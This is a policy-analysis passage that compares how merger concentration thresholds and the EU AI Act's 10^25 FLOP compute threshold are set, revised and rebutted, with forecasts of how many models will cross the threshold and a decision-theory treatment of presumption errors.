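The record has to include models whose providers did not attempt a rebuttal. Suppose providers notify 60 models, contest 12 classifications and win 3 times. Successful rebuttals amount to 5% of notified models, but the share of false positives could be far higher, because some of the 9 rejections may have been mistakes and some providers of mediocre models may have found it easier to comply than to argue.

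Researchers could test a random 10 of the 48 uncontested models. If 2 turned out to have been well behind the leaders at notification, the best estimate would be about 10 false positives among the 48. The 95% confidence interval would be wide, from 2 to 25, so it would be worth testing all 48. That would be affordable if the models were on the market and their providers had kept the original versions available.

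Rebuttal records can't reveal false negatives. To find them, the AI Office would need to test a sample of models below 10^25 FLOP, preferably with more from just below that threshold. The AI Office can ask most providers for records of the compute they used, and exempt open-source developers often publish enough for others to calculate how much they used.

These numbers are only useful if they are accurate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Publishing the numbers would help a little even before then, because former employees, competitors and independent testers could challenge a figure that looked wrong.

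The FTC avoided naming companies by publishing totals covering 16 years and many hundreds of markets. The AI Office could publish similar totals, but anonymity would be harder to preserve because only a few companies train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. An entry for a video model at 1–2 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, might identify its developer. Publishing a delayed record that names released models would be more honest than implying that developers are anonymous, and it would let researchers test the models themselves.

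## How have courts and agencies revised the merger thresholds?

An agency with good records of past cases can use them to revise its threshold, and the US merger agencies can do so without going to Congress. The AI Act contains its compute threshold, but no US statute contains an HHI level. The agencies set the levels in guidelines and have changed them several times:

| Guidelines | Issued by | Highly concentrated market | Mergers in that market that the agencies would normally challenge or presume harmful |
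|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Justice Department | Four largest firms have at least 75% | Firms with at least 4% each, 10% and 2%, or 15% and 1% |
| 1982 | Justice Department | HHI above 1,800 | HHI rises by 100 or more |
| 1992 | Justice Department and FTC | HHI above 1,800 | HHI rises by more than 100 |
| 2010 | Justice Department and FTC | HHI above 2,500 | HHI rises by more than 200 |
| 2023 | Justice Department and FTC | HHI above 1,800 | HHI rises by more than 100 |

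The 2023 guidelines also presume harm in less concentrated markets if the merged firm has a market share of more than 30% and the HHI rises by more than 100.

### What drove each change

The 1968 guidelines based their numerical thresholds on the economics and case law of the time. Donald Turner, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was both an economist and a lawyer. The Supreme Court had recently ruled against mergers that produced market shares as low as 4.49%, so thresholds of a few percent were consistent with its decisions.

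In 1982 William Baxter, President Reagan's antitrust chief, replaced the four-firm share with the HHI, which also reflects how evenly the firms divide the market. Economic thinking had changed by then, and Baxter shared many of the Chicago School's doubts about merger enforcement. But the department noted that an HHI of 1,800 corresponded roughly to a four-firm share of 70%, so its definition of a concentrated market had barely changed.

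However, all the smallest mergers that the department would have challenged in 1968 were probably safe by 1982. A merger between two firms with 4% of the market each adds only 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 points to the HHI, and one between firms with 15% and 1% adds 30. In 1982 the department was unlikely to challenge a rise of less than 50 points, except when a leading firm with at least 35% of the market bought a competitor.

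The 1992 revision kept the numerical thresholds but changed their legal meaning. The new guidelines stated when the agencies would presume harm and what could overcome that presumption, while the 1982 guidelines had predicted when the department would sue. The revision also drew on newer economic research into how a merged firm might raise prices without coordinating with its competitors. The government's defeat in *Baker Hughes* two years earlier had shown that a high HHI alone might not be enough to win a case.

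The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 mainly because of their enforcement experience. They had rarely challenged mergers just above an HHI of 1,800, and they said the higher levels described their practice more accurately. Carl Shapiro, who later defended the merger presumption with Hovenkamp, was then the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist.

The 2023 revision was largely a change of policy. In 2021, President Biden asked the agencies to consider revising their guidelines as part of a wider campaign against concentration. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) called the new guidelines a "major departure" from the 2010 version and a sign of more aggressive enforcement. The Justice Department (2023) also credited the agencies' experience, developments in law and economics, and more than 30,000 public comments. The FTC approved the guidelines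 3–0, but all three commissioners were Democrats, so the vote does not show bipartisan agreement.

### The same merger under four sets of guidelines

In the six-firm example, the two smallest firms each have 10% of the market. Their merger raises the HHI by 200 points to 2,050. The agencies would have treated it as follows:

| Guidelines | Treatment of the merger |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The Justice Department is likely to challenge it |
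| 1992 | The agencies presume that it is harmful |
| 2010 | No presumption, but it may raise significant concerns and often deserves scrutiny |
| 2023 | The agencies presume that it is harmful |

The merger meets neither condition of the 2010 presumption, because the HHI is below 2,500 and rises by exactly 200, while the presumption requires a rise of more than 200. Under the 2023 thresholds, it meets the HHI test but not the market share test, because the merged firm's share is 20%.

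A market of equal-sized firms shows how far the 2010 revision moved the line. If two of *n* equal firms merge, the HHI afterwards is:

HHI = 10,000 × (n + 2) / n²

| Equal firms before the merger | HHI after | Rise | Presumption in 1992 and 2023? | Presumption in 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,800 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 2,222 | 556 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 1,837 | 408 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 1,563 | 313 | No | No |

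The 2010 guidelines dropped the presumption for mergers that left five or six competitors. Kwoka's retrospectives suggest that this was a mistake, because prices rose after most such mergers in his data. His sample has limits, but it supports the return to an HHI threshold of 1,800.

In 2023 the agencies also lowered the required rise in HHI from 200 points to 100, but this change has less support. Bhattacharya and colleagues could not distinguish the price effects of packaged-goods mergers that added 100 to 200 points from those of mergers that added fewer. If the agencies had restored the old HHI level but kept the 2010 requirement for the rise, the six-firm merger would have fallen outside the presumption by one point.

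### When enforcement departs from the guidelines

Agencies can change their policy without changing their guidelines. The six-firm merger leaves five significant competitors. Under the 1992 guidelines, in force until August 2010, the agencies were supposed to presume that it was harmful. But by 2008–2011, according to Kwoka's figures, the FTC had stopped acting against mergers that left more than four significant competitors. A company that relied on the published level in 2009 would have greatly overestimated its risk of FTC action.

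The 2010 revision therefore made the guidelines reflect the agencies' actual enforcement more accurately. It also made lenient enforcement official policy. The agencies had not first established whether the mergers they had allowed were harmless, and revising a threshold to match past practice can make past mistakes permanent.

Tougher guidelines do not guarantee tougher enforcement. The law firm Dechert, which tracks significant US merger investigations, found that the agencies completed fewer in the first three quarters of 2023, just before they adopted the lower thresholds, than in the same period of any year since 2011. The count is a weak measure of strictness because it also depends on how many mergers companies propose and how many they abandon.

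Fisher observes in *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines* that the guidelines tend to change direction "with the political winds". However, the 2023 guidelines survived the next change of government. Many lawyers expected the second Trump administration to withdraw them, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*, but on 18 February 2025 the leaders of both agencies confirmed that they would stay in effect. The law firm Axinn explains in *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, wanted to give companies stability and predictability. Axinn still expected enforcement decisions to change and the agencies to become more open to divestitures and other remedies.

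Ferguson left room to revise the 2023 merger guidelines "if experience teaches that revisions are appropriate", as quoted in Vedder's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden-era merger guidelines*. Collins still treated the guidelines as current in August 2026, and no later amendment or replacement can be confirmed.

### How courts have received the new levels

Guidelines gain legal weight when judges use them. An agency cites its thresholds in a lawsuit, a judge adopts them as a sensible measure of concentration, and later judges can cite that decision as well as the guidelines. The Supreme Court has rarely ruled on the substance of merger law since it decided *General Dynamics* in the mid-1970s, so lower courts have had few other sources for an HHI threshold.

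In *Heinz* (2001), the D.C. Circuit relied on the 1992 guidelines when it found that a 510-point rise in concentration was easily enough to trigger the presumption. In *H&R Block* (2011), a trial judge used the 2010 guidelines' more lenient thresholds of 2,500 and 200, about a year after the agencies adopted them. Courts did not have to follow the agencies' thresholds, and *Baker Hughes* shows that a court can accept the agencies' measure of concentration and still rule against them.

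The return to 1,800 has met little resistance so far, mostly because it has not changed the outcome of prominent cases. The mergers in *Tapestry* and *Kroger* also exceeded the 2010 levels, so neither judge had to choose between the two sets of thresholds. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* called it an open question whether courts would accept the guidelines, because some of their theories of harm resembled ones that judges had recently rejected. That doubt applies less to the HHI thresholds, which the agencies had used for most of the previous four decades.

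Only a case like the six-firm merger, with an HHI between 1,800 and 2,500, would test which threshold courts follow. The government could cite decisions from before 2010 that used the lower threshold, and the companies could cite later ones that used the higher one. The 30% share from *Philadelphia National Bank* would not help the government, because the merged firm has only 20%. A judge could also avoid choosing between the thresholds by treating the presumption as weak at this level and deciding the case on other evidence, as the sliding scale in *Baker Hughes* allows.

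Judges may soon have more influence over the thresholds. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported in September 2026 that the FTC was moving to challenge mergers only in federal court. Under the older system, the FTC could also bring a case before its own administrative judge, with an appeal to the commissioners, who, unlike federal judges, had approved the guidelines containing the thresholds.

Canada's approach is more rigid. In June 2024, its parliament put the thresholds from the 2023 US guidelines into the competition statute, so judges have to apply them and the competition authority cannot change them if they turn out to be wrong.

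### The notification threshold changes by formula

Congress uses a different method for the size above which companies must report a merger. It raised the basic threshold to $50 million in 2001 and ordered the FTC to adjust it every year from 2005, in line with the country's gross national product (GNP), the total income of its residents and businesses:

Threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal year 2003)

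The FTC publishes the new figure each January. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The formula can also lower the threshold, as it did after the financial crisis, from $65.2 million in 2009 to $63.4 million in 2010.

The agencies have no discretion in the calculation, so companies can predict the result and a new administration cannot use it to change policy. The adjustment suits a threshold in dollars, which would otherwise cover ever smaller mergers as prices rose and the economy grew. The HHI does not need it because it is calculated from percentages.

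But the formula only keeps the threshold the same size relative to the economy. Wollmann's research on the deals that Congress exempted suggests that $50 million may have been too high in 2001. If it was, the indexed figure is too high today. The FTC cannot correct the threshold through its annual adjustment, however much evidence it has.

### The EU's new guidelines

The European Commission can also revise its HHI levels without legislation, but its guidelines bind it more tightly than the American agencies' guidelines bind them. Baker McKenzie's *The Commission's proposed merger guidelines* (2026) explains that, under EU case law, the Commission must justify any departure from its guidelines. A company can therefore use the guidelines against the Commission in court. The American agencies present their guidelines as non-binding and keep their discretion in each case.

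The Commission left its 2004 levels unchanged for more than two decades. It began consulting on a revision in May 2025 and published a draft on 30 April 2026. On 7 December it adopted the new guidelines, which replace separate texts from 2004 and 2008, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reported.

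Neither report gives the final HHI levels. In the draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), the signs that a merger of competitors is probably harmless changed only a little:

| Sign that a merger is probably harmless | 2004 rules | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share below about 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Combined share below 50% and HHI rise below 150 | Only for the simplified procedure | Yes |
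| HHI below 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| HHI between 1,000 and 2,000 and rise below 250 | Yes | Yes |
| HHI above 2,000 and rise below 150 | Yes | No |

*A New Playbook For M&A In The EU* (Van Nieuwenborgh, 2026) describes the 25% share as a new safe harbour, but the preamble to the EU's 2004 merger regulation already contained it. The draft made it more prominent. The removal of the last row matters mainly for mergers that take a firm's share to 50% or more. If a firm with 49% buys a competitor with 1.5%, the HHI rises by only 147 points. That merger would have qualified in 2004, unless a special circumstance applied (such as one of the firms already having at least 50%), but would not qualify under the draft.

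The draft also came closer to a presumption of harm than the 2004 guidelines had. If a merger took the HHI above 2,000 and raised it by more than a negligible amount, the Commission would need substantial evidence against harm before clearing it. The European Round Table for Industry, which represents large companies, objected in its comments on the draft and wanted the requirement to apply only to mergers that give a firm a dominant position.

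The draft has no clear rule for the six-firm merger. With an HHI of 2,050, the merger would need substantial evidence in its favour, but the merged firm's share is 20%, and the draft says that the Commission typically needs substantial additional evidence to find harm when the share is below 25%. Baker McKenzie recommended that the Commission clarify the role of its safe harbours before adopting the guidelines.

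Policy goals shaped the European revision more than research on past mergers did. In its press release *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026), the European Commission cited geopolitics, innovation and the need for industrial scale, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of building "Europe's next champions". The Commission also ordered an economic study, but on how mergers affect innovation and investment over time. The law firm Reed Smith welcomed the draft in *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* and expected fewer hurdles for mergers that support European competitiveness. Law firms that advise merging companies have an interest in such a change.

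The final guidelines also contain an "innovation shield", a safe harbour for certain mergers that involve start-ups or research projects. In the draft, it covered companies that did not compete in the same or closely related fields. Competitors could still qualify if their market shares were low enough and at least three comparable independent research projects would remain. Counting projects makes sense when a company has no sales yet, and therefore no market share from which to calculate an HHI.

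The Commission cleared more than 99% of the mergers it decided on over the past ten years, about 95% of those without conditions. A change in its HHI levels will therefore affect few outcomes directly, though it may change which mergers companies propose.

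## How is the compute threshold being revised?

The EU's compute threshold is set in a statute, like Canada's merger thresholds, but the European Commission can change it without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the figure itself, through a measure called a delegated act. No such act can be confirmed as of early December 2026, so the threshold appears to still be the 10^25 FLOP that lawmakers agreed on in 2023.

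### The power to change the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". But the article sets no review date and no test of necessity, so in practice the Commission decides when to act. It can also add benchmarks and indicators, which would let it define high-impact capabilities by test results as well as compute. In its answers to common questions, the Commission also mentions introducing additional thresholds.

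The article gives more efficient hardware and better algorithms as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can then pass it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover a fixed level of capability, but the Act compares models with the best models of their time.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either institution can block the act by objecting within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany could not block a change by themselves. They cannot amend the act, but either institution can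 revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

American merger agencies can revise their guidelines without such a veto, but courts don't have to follow them, whereas a delegated act would bind both providers and courts.

Parliament and the Council could also have changed the threshold in the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's consolidated text shows that they did not.

### The politics of 10^25

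Neither Article 51 nor Recital 111 explains why lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP. After the political agreement in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The historical data in Kumar and Manning fit this explanation. They show only four models above the threshold at the end of 2023. The largest was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

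The threshold was therefore a fifth of the largest known training run when lawmakers agreed on it. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is a fiftieth of the largest run. Restoring the original ratio would mean raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral had the most obvious interest, as the only EU developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its two models on the list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would both fall below a threshold of 10^26. Some experts also favoured a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk.

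The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. It planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, their advisory body on the Act. There is no confirmed public account of what it told them.

An internal Commission note leaked in February 2026. According to press coverage summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for 2026 and given low priority to specifying the qualitative criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the criteria would be postponed beyond the year. The order of work is still odd, because a new threshold cannot correct false negatives caused by unusually efficient training, but better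 criteria might.

By April the plan looked less firm. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk's summary mentions a review of technological developments but no change to the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted an act before the end of the year, the act would not take effect until spring 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both said earlier that they would not object.

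The delay may have prevented a mistake, because raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025 would have left most of Anthropic's 2026 models outside the presumption. The Commission has been receiving notifications since August 2025, so it should now have better compute figures than any outside researcher.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

The main argument for a higher threshold is that the current one will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning tried to estimate how many by forecasting the world's AI compute and dividing it among models.

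They started with two estimates of how fast total AI compute grows each year, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They gave the lower one three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The rest would go to models of different sizes in roughly the same pattern as in 2017–2023, when models that were ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. The researchers ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. These are the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets:

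| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method's intervals contained the actual counts for 2020–2023, but this is a weak test because the researchers had fitted the method to data from those years. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025 is a better test. The median forecast rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in mid-2025.

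There is no reliable current count. The forecast of 77 by the end of 2026 may be about right, but developers now disclose too little for anyone outside the Commission to check it.

There is some reason to think the forecasts for 10^26 are too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from investment in the largest training run. It predicted about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch has published estimates above 10^26 for at least four models (Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4), and there are certainly others. Both forecasts assumed that training runs would keep growing quickly, but Anthropic made much of its progress in 2026 without exceeding 10^26.

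The number of models subject to the Act's extra duties could also differ from the number above the threshold. Kumar and Manning point out that some models never reach the EU market, and that it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model can take on duties of their own, a possibility the forecast leaves out.

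### Fixed and relative thresholds

The last column of the table shows what would happen under a relative threshold, tied to the largest training run to date. Going by the differences between the medians, the fixed threshold of 10^25 catches about 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The relative threshold catches about 15 each year. Over the four years, the fixed threshold catches about 142 new models and the relative one about 60.

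A fixed threshold covers more models over time because the largest training runs keep growing. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, it becomes ten times larger relative to a fixed threshold in about 18 months.

The stability of the relative threshold is partly built into the forecast. Suppose the largest model takes 16% of a year's training compute, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale. All the models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest itself, share 90%. If their average size is 40% of the largest, their number is:

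0.90 / (0.40 × 0.16) ≈ 14

The result doesn't depend on the total amount of compute, so it stays the same however fast AI grows, as long as the industry keeps dividing its compute in the same way. The number of models would fall if only two or three companies could afford the largest runs, and rise if many companies caught up. The wide interval for 2028, from 7 to 35 models, reflects some of this uncertainty.

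### Testing four update rules

The Commission could raise the threshold once, raise it on a schedule, tie it to the largest training run, or set it to cover a chosen number of models. The last option comes from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study does not represent the Commission's views.

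Epoch's mid-2025 list, which has compute figures for 25 of its 33 models, allows a rough comparison. The scheduled rise in the table is an assumed doubling of the threshold every six months since December 2023, close to the fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute that the Joint Research Centre study cites.

| Rule | Threshold in mid-2025 (FLOP) | Models above it, of 25 | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) |
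|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10^25 | 25 | 10^25 |
| One-off rise | 10^26 | 2 | 10^26 |
| Doubling every six months | 8 × 10^25 | 2 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Top 10 models | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 | Unknown |
| Top 20 models | 1.2 × 10^25 | 20 | Unknown |

The scheduled rise fails most clearly. Its threshold would now be higher than the compute of any model for which Epoch has an estimate, so the presumption might cover no models. The largest known run grew about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, while the schedule multiplied the threshold by 64. Larger runs may have gone unreported, but a schedule does not adjust if growth slows or moves to other kinds of compute.

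The number of models a rule covers doesn't show whether it covers the right ones. Five models from the previous discussion of errors are useful for this, because their compute and their distance from the best model at release are roughly known. Here the relative threshold resets every three months, as Kumar and Manning suggest:

| Model | Points behind the best | No change | 10^26 | Doubling | Tenth of largest | Top 20 |
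|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 5 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 5 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |

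If a model three points behind the best counts as matching it and a model five points behind does not, an ideal rule would cover R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 and exclude the other two. None of the rules does this. These are hard cases, so they are a poor guide to the average error rate, but they do show each rule's trade-offs.

**A one-off rise to 10^26 FLOP** would remove false positives just above the current threshold, such as Mistral Large, but add false negatives among the most capable models, such as GPT-5. GPT-4.5 would still be covered, at least on Epoch's newer compute estimate. The relief for the AI Office would be temporary. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than they expect above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

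A threshold tied to the largest run does better on these five models, but still no better than the current threshold. It would also have produced more false positives in 2024. A tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would have covered Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, both of which trailed the leading models. xAI's release of Grok 3 in February 2025 would then have raised the threshold ninefold at the next reset. In the table, the rule covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week after Grok 3, only because of the three-month delay. A similar model released that summer would have fallen below the threshold.

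One inefficient developer could therefore raise the threshold for everyone. Transformer reported that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Erben and colleagues add that leading laboratories could time their disclosures to move the threshold, and that other developers would find it hard to plan.

Covering the top 20 models would have worked about as well on the five cases, and it would let the Commission match its workload to its staff. But the Commission would need to know every model's compute to rank them, and Epoch has no figures for eight of its 33 models. If all eight had used more compute than the rest, the top-20 threshold in mid-2025 would have been 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25, and the top-10 threshold would have been 1.5 × 10^26. A provider planning a training run could not work out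 its model's rank, so the Commission would still have to publish a threshold in FLOP.

The threshold for the presumption also determines when providers must notify the Commission. If it rose to 10^26, providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have a clear trigger for reporting them, so the Commission would have less information the next time it wanted to revise the threshold. The Commission could keep a lower threshold for notification alone, but that would probably require legislation, since Article 51(3) covers the thresholds for classification.

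Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by a permanent expert body over a formula or fixed review dates. The body would publish likely future thresholds so that developers could plan. Continuous assessment suits the uncertainty better than a schedule, but it is hard to combine with the Article 97 procedure. If the Commission adjusted the threshold every six months, the period for objections would take up at least half of each interval. An automatic formula, like the one for American merger notifications, would avoid these repeated objection periods, although nobody has tested whether Article 51(3) allows one.

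The study also found that the case for regular increases would be weaker if training after the main run raised capability while adding little compute, or if algorithmic progress outpaced the growth of compute. It found no sign of the first at the time. Evidence of both has since emerged. DeepSeek made R1 with reinforcement learning that used little compute, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of annual efficiency gains exceeds the growth in compute. The case for raising the threshold is therefore weaker than it was when France and Germany made it.

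No rule in the test catches R1. A threshold low enough to do so would also catch many older and weaker models, so the study treats lowering the threshold as a last resort. The Commission's better options are to designate such models individually or to add benchmarks, which Article 51(3) also allows.

### California's annual review

Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the law's definitions still cover models and developers at the frontier. It reports its recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change the threshold of 10^26 operations. There is no confirmation yet that the department has issued its first report.

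The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A fixed number meets these criteria fairly well, but a threshold based on rank or on the largest training run does not, because developers would need to know their competitors' compute to apply it.

The department will have to consider evidence that the current threshold is too high. Anthropic prefers 10^25, the threshold that France and Germany wanted the EU to abandon.

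## Does a presumption suit AI models as well as it suits mergers?

Choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP trades one kind of error for another, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind does. So does the choice of whether to have a presumption at all. Competition economists analyze such choices with decision theory, the study of how to act when the outcome is uncertain. Frederick Beckner and Steven Salop applied it to antitrust rules in 1999, and Salop's *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions* (2015) uses it to explain the presumption from *Philadelphia National Bank*.

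### The break-even share

Suppose that a share *p* of the cases above a line are truly risky, meaning harmful mergers or models with high-impact capabilities. Wrongly including a harmless case costs L_over, and missing a risky one costs L_miss. An authority that treats every case above the line as risky makes only false positives there, at an average cost of (1 − p) × L_over per case. If it treats none of them as risky, it makes only false negatives, at an average cost of p × L_miss. Presuming risk is cheaper when:

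p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_over

Rearranged, this gives the break-even share:

p > L_over / (L_over + L_miss)

If missing a risky case is as harmful as including a safe one, the presumption is justified only when more than half of the cases above the threshold are risky. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the share only has to exceed 10%.

Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, gives an example of business conduct that gains consumers $10 million if it is beneficial and costs them $20 million if it is harmful. Consumers break even from allowing all such conduct if 10 / (10 + 20), or 33%, of it is harmful. If 40% is harmful, allowing all of it costs consumers an average of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = $2 million per case, so a ban is better for them even though most of the conduct is beneficial.

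### Which error costs more

In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago School law professor who later became a judge, argued that false positives do more harm than false negatives in antitrust. High prices attract new competitors, so a monopoly that a court overlooks will probably not last, but a mistaken ruling may bind other courts for decades. If he was right, L_over is large and an authority should presume harm only when it is very likely.

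Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, replied that decision theory is neutral and that conservative writers had biased it against intervention by mistakenly assuming, for example, that courts cannot tell harmful conduct from competition. Salop thinks that without a presumption too many harmful mergers would go ahead, since companies have a lot to gain from them and agencies that fear losing in court accept weak settlements. But he admits that the effect of a rule on companies' future behaviour is hard to estimate, and suggests treating blocking a harmless merger and allowing a harmful one as equally harmful by default.

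Easterbrook's argument partly applies to the AI Act. A model that the presumption misses will stop matching the most advanced models once competitors overtake it, so the false negative corrects itself. A false positive can last longer, because Article 52 provides no later review for a model classified through its compute. However, a missed model may still be dangerous after competitors overtake it, because it keeps its abilities and, if the developer has published its weights, nobody can withdraw them.

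### An illustrative group of 40 models

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 40 models are above the compute threshold and 15 of them have high-impact capabilities. A conclusive presumption would wrongly include the other 25, while having no presumption would miss the 15. The conclusive presumption is better if missing a model is more than 25 / 15, or about 1.67, times as harmful as wrongly including one.

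Now suppose that providers can rebut the presumption, and that the Commission correctly exempts 20 of the 25 weaker models but also wrongly exempts, on average, 1.5 of the 15 capable ones. Rebuttal then avoids losses of 20 × L_over and adds losses of 1.5 × L_miss, so it is worth allowing as long as a miss does less than 20 / 1.5 = 13.3 times as much harm as an over-inclusion.

This table gives the total cost of errors under each rule, with L_over as the unit:

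| L_miss / L_over | No presumption | Conclusive presumption | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 25 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 300 | 25 | 35 |

The rebuttable presumption does the least harm of the three whenever a miss is between 0.37 and 13.3 times as harmful as an over-inclusion. That range is wide enough that a legislator with only a rough idea of how the two errors compare could still reasonably choose it. Under the default assumption that the two errors are equally harmful, a conclusive presumption would be a mistake here but a rebuttable one would not.

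The range depends on how well the Commission judges the evidence. If it wrongly exempted 5 capable models instead of 1.5, rebuttal would be worth allowing only if a miss were less than four times as bad as an over-inclusion.

These figures also leave out the cost of the procedure. When a miss causes five times the loss of an over-inclusion, rebuttal reduces the total loss from 25 × L_over to 12.5 × L_over. If all 40 providers contested their classification, the procedure would use up that saving unless each case cost the provider and the Commission less than 0.31 × L_over combined.

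### How good the rebuttal evidence has to be

Salop's 2015 article explains the sliding scale in *Baker Hughes* with a group of 100 mergers, 80 of them harmful. If the evidence at trial is wrong 25% of the time, 15 of the 20 beneficial mergers will look beneficial, but so will 20 of the 80 harmful ones. Most of the mergers that look beneficial are therefore harmful, and a court would do better to ignore the evidence and rely on the presumption. If the evidence is wrong only 10% of the time, 18 beneficial mergers and 8 harmful ones look beneficial, so the court should use it. The court should also use evidence that is wrong 25% of the time if only 60 of the 100 mergers are harmful.

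His 2017 article puts this in a formula. An authority should accept a rebuttal if:

P(evidence | harmless) / P(evidence | risky) > (L_miss / L_over) × (risky cases / harmless cases)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to a harmless case. In the example with 40 models, a weak model succeeds in rebutting the presumption with probability 20 / 25 = 0.8 and a capable one with probability 1.5 / 15 = 0.1, a ratio of 8. There are 15 / 25 = 0.6 capable models for every weak one. The authority should therefore accept the evidence while L_miss / L_over is below 8 / 0.6 = 13.3, the same limit as before.

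The formula also supports the Commission's plan to demand better evidence for models far above the threshold. Suppose four out of five models trained with more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities. Evidence of the same quality would then justify an exemption only if a miss were less than twice as harmful as an over-inclusion.

Salop distinguishes evidence that undermines the facts behind a presumption from evidence that merely offsets it. If a provider finds a counting error and shows that its model took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption no longer applies. Poor benchmark results only offset the presumption, because the compute figure is still correct and remains a reason to suspect that the model has capabilities the tests didn't detect.

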